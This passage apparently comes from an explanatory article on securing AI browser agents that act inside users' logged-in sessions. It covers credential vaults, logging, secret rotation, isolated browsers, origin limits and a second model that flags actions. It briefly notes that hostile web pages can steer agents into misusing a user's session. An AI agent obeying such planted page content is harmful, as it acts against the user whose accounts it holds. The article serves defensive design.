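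Narrow tokens replace the password with something less valuable. *AI Identity* describes an arrangement in which the agent holds only a reference to a credential, and the vault either calls the service itself or returns a token that works only for that call. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) covers similar designs, in which a custodian holds the credential, checks the permission and carries out the operation. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keys that never leave a hardware chip, each limited to one service, and a mandate signed by a person. All of these need cooperation from the service, so they don't work with an electricity company that offers customers only a password. The custodian also becomes an attractive target because it holds everyone's credentials.

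Logs are useful only if they record enough. Bitwarden, which sells a password manager that competes with 1Password, complains that many browser tools give little information about why an agent acted or which permission it used. 1Password's usage history lists the logins that the user granted, so the user knows where to look after an incident, but what happened next is recorded in the agent's log or the website's.

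Replacing a secret is the only measure here that helps once someone has copied it, and organizations are slow to replace them. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked in January 2026. The share was 77% for secrets from 2025. The company attributes the delay to fear of outages, since a program that still uses the old key will stop working. A household can change one password in a few minutes if it knows which password leaked.

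### Whether an agent belongs in a logged-in session

Researchers disagree about whether such layers can be enough. Trail of Bits considers inadequate isolation the root cause of the weaknesses it found. It argues that an agent with the user's access can become a way into any service the browser can reach. In the short term, it recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser that isn't signed in as the user and has no access to the user's data. The firm admits that this removes much of what makes browser agents attractive. Users could sign in again inside the separate browser when a task requires it, but that would be less convenient.

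For the longer term, Trail of Bits suggests extending the same-origin policy to the agent's whole conversation. Once the agent had loaded a page from one origin, it could send requests only to that origin. If the conversation contained material from several origins, the agent could send no requests at all, because nobody could tell which origin had influenced the model. This is much stricter than Chrome's origin sets. An agent that had opened power.example could not go to forum.example for advice, so it would miss the honest posts there as well as the hostile one.

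Brave also favors isolation. It decided against asking for permission on each site because people learn to ignore repeated prompts that give little context. The browser still asks for permission when a second model flags an action as not matching the user's request.

Wang, Li and Tian expect better design to improve how people respond to agent permission prompts, as it did with browsers' warnings about insecure connections. Most people ignored the early warnings, but responses improved after researchers simplified the wording, reduced the number of warnings and made the safe choice automatic. Wang, Li and Tian also argue that a limit the user sets directly is more reliable than a model's guess. Software can check a rule such as "read only this folder" exactly. Hall and Sen make a similar argument for 1Password, saying that AI changes how an action begins, but the extension's boundaries stay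 fixed and don't depend on a model interpreting rules correctly.

Hall and Sen are right about the boundaries that 1Password controls, but Hossen's agents did their damage inside a session, which a password manager doesn't control. Isolating the agent in a separate browser doesn't remove this risk, because once the user signs in there, a hostile page can misuse that session too. Isolation does reduce the number of accounts at risk, from every account the user has open to the few that the task needs.

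The choice therefore depends on the task. An agent that compares prices needs no login, so isolation barely limits it and should be the default. An agent that fetches an invoice needs one account, and a separate profile with a confirmed login suits it well. The choice is hardest for an assistant that works across someone's email, calendar and bank all day. Isolation would protect little because the user would have to sign in to all three, and it would be exhausting to confirm every action. Here Hossen's approach seems the most promising, because the service stops treating a valid session as proof that the user chose the action. But it protects only the services that adopt it, and Hossen notes that the agent keeps the rest of the user's authority.
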